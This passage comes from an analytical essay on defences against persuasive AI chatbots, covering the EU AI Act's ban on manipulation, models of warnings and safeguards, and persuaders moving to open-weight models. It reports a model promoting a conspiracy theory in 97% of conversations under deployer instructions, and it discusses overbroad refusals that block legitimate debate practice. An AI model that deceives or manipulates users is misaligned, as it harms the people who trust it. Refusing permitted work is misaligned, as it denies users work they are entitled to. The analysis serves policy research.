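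Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's character. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company tells the model not to deceive users or manipulate them against their interests, even if a deployer instructs it to. But Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, promoted the conspiracy theory in 97% of its conversations. A written principle is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do under a deployer's instructions. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

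### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act goes further than disclosure. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- they use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- they aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
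- they lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The condition about harm excludes much of what the persuasion trials measured. A chatbot probably meets all four conditions if it uses invented evidence to talk a patient out of cancer treatment or cheats people out of their savings. It's much less clear that a chatbot breaks the law by moving someone's view of housing policy 12 points with accurate facts, even if it hides its purpose. Under the Act's recitals, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

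Unlike a technical safeguard, the ban applies to deployers as well as developers, so a company in the EU can't escape it by switching to an open-weight model. But a foreign influence operation can ignore the law as easily as it can ignore a safeguard, and regulators can punish only the deployers they can identify.

### Comparing how much persuasion remains

To compare the two kinds of defence, we need to know how many people or conversations each one reaches as well as how well it works. If a share *u* of people receive a warning, and the warning removes a share *r* of the persuasive effect, the share that remains is:

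remaining persuasion = 1 − *u* × *r*

A warning that halves persuasion and reaches half of people leaves 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it.

For a safeguard, let *m* be the share of persuasive conversations that run on protected models, and *s* the share of the effect that the safeguard removes:

remaining persuasion = 1 − *m* × *s*

If protected models host 80% of these conversations and the safeguard removes 90% of the effect, 28% remains. That is far better than the warning, but it assumes that persuaders stay where they are. If a share *d* of those on protected models move to equally persuasive unprotected ones, then:

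remaining persuasion = 1 − *m* × (1 − *d*) × *s*

When half of them move, 64% of the persuasion remains. Once about 65% have moved, the safeguard is no better than the warning, and when all of them have moved, it has no effect.

If the two defences work independently, we can multiply what each leaves:

| Situation | No warning | Warning reaches half of people |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 75% |
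| Safeguard, nobody moves | 28% | 21% |
| Safeguard, half of persuaders move | 64% | 48% |
| Safeguard, all persuaders move | 100% | 75% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how many persuaders would move. Those with the most harmful aims would probably move first, so the remaining persuasion could be more harmful than average.

Persuaders who moved to open models would keep most of their effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, open models without persuasion training had about three-quarters of the effect of commercial ones (7.3 versus 9.8 points). If persuaders who moved lost a quarter of their effect, the persuasion remaining in the third row would fall from 64% to 54%. With persuasion training, the open models reached 9.6 points, so persuaders would lose almost nothing by moving.

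The last column of the table also assumes that the warning reaches people on every model, which a browser or a school could arrange. If the warning appeared only on protected models, persuaders who moved to unprotected ones would escape both defences. If half of them moved, the share of persuasion remaining would rise from 48% to 63%, only slightly below the share with the safeguard alone.

Developers can also use displacement to excuse weaker safeguards. Google's framework lets the company take into account that similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds less risk. This reasoning holds for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model becomes the standard for all of them. Google writes that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

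### Why neither kind of defence is enough alone

The best argument for model-side safeguards is that people can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, while a model can often identify which of its own claims are false. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims as soon as it received the accuracy rule, so it already had much of the information it needed. A built-in rule also works for people who skip warnings, forget lessons or trust the chatbot completely, and it can reduce false claims without making users suspicious of accurate ones. Across all four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, so lowering their trust would probably also lead them to reject some accurate corrections.

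But being selective requires developers to judge reliably which theories are false enough to refuse, and a wrong decision would affect every user at once. On questions of value, such as how high taxes should be, a refusal would also block students practising for a debate and campaigns making an honest case. A company can also use the same control to stop its model from making sound arguments against the company's interests.

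User-side defences are better suited to politics because they don't require anyone to decide whether an argument is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot that was almost entirely accurate. An accuracy rule would have removed little of what that chatbot said. A warning can also protect someone using an open-weight model or a dishonest service, as long as it comes from another source.

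Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may not make good arguments much less persuasive. In one condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told 132 people who believed a conspiracy theory that the AI would try to change their minds, and the AI was about as effective as it was with people who had not been told. The experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed a smaller loss. But the result makes it more plausible that people who know a chatbot's aim still respond to strong evidence, unlike the people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial, who had read that the chatbot was politically biased against them.

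The defences can also support each other. Deployers send their instructions to a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer could detect an instruction to persuade and require a notice in the chat window. The notice would give people the specific information that made Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure effective, without relying on the deployer to disclose it. This arrangement would need checks, because a deployer could describe the task misleadingly and a developer might be lenient with a large customer. It would not cover persuaders who use open-weight models.
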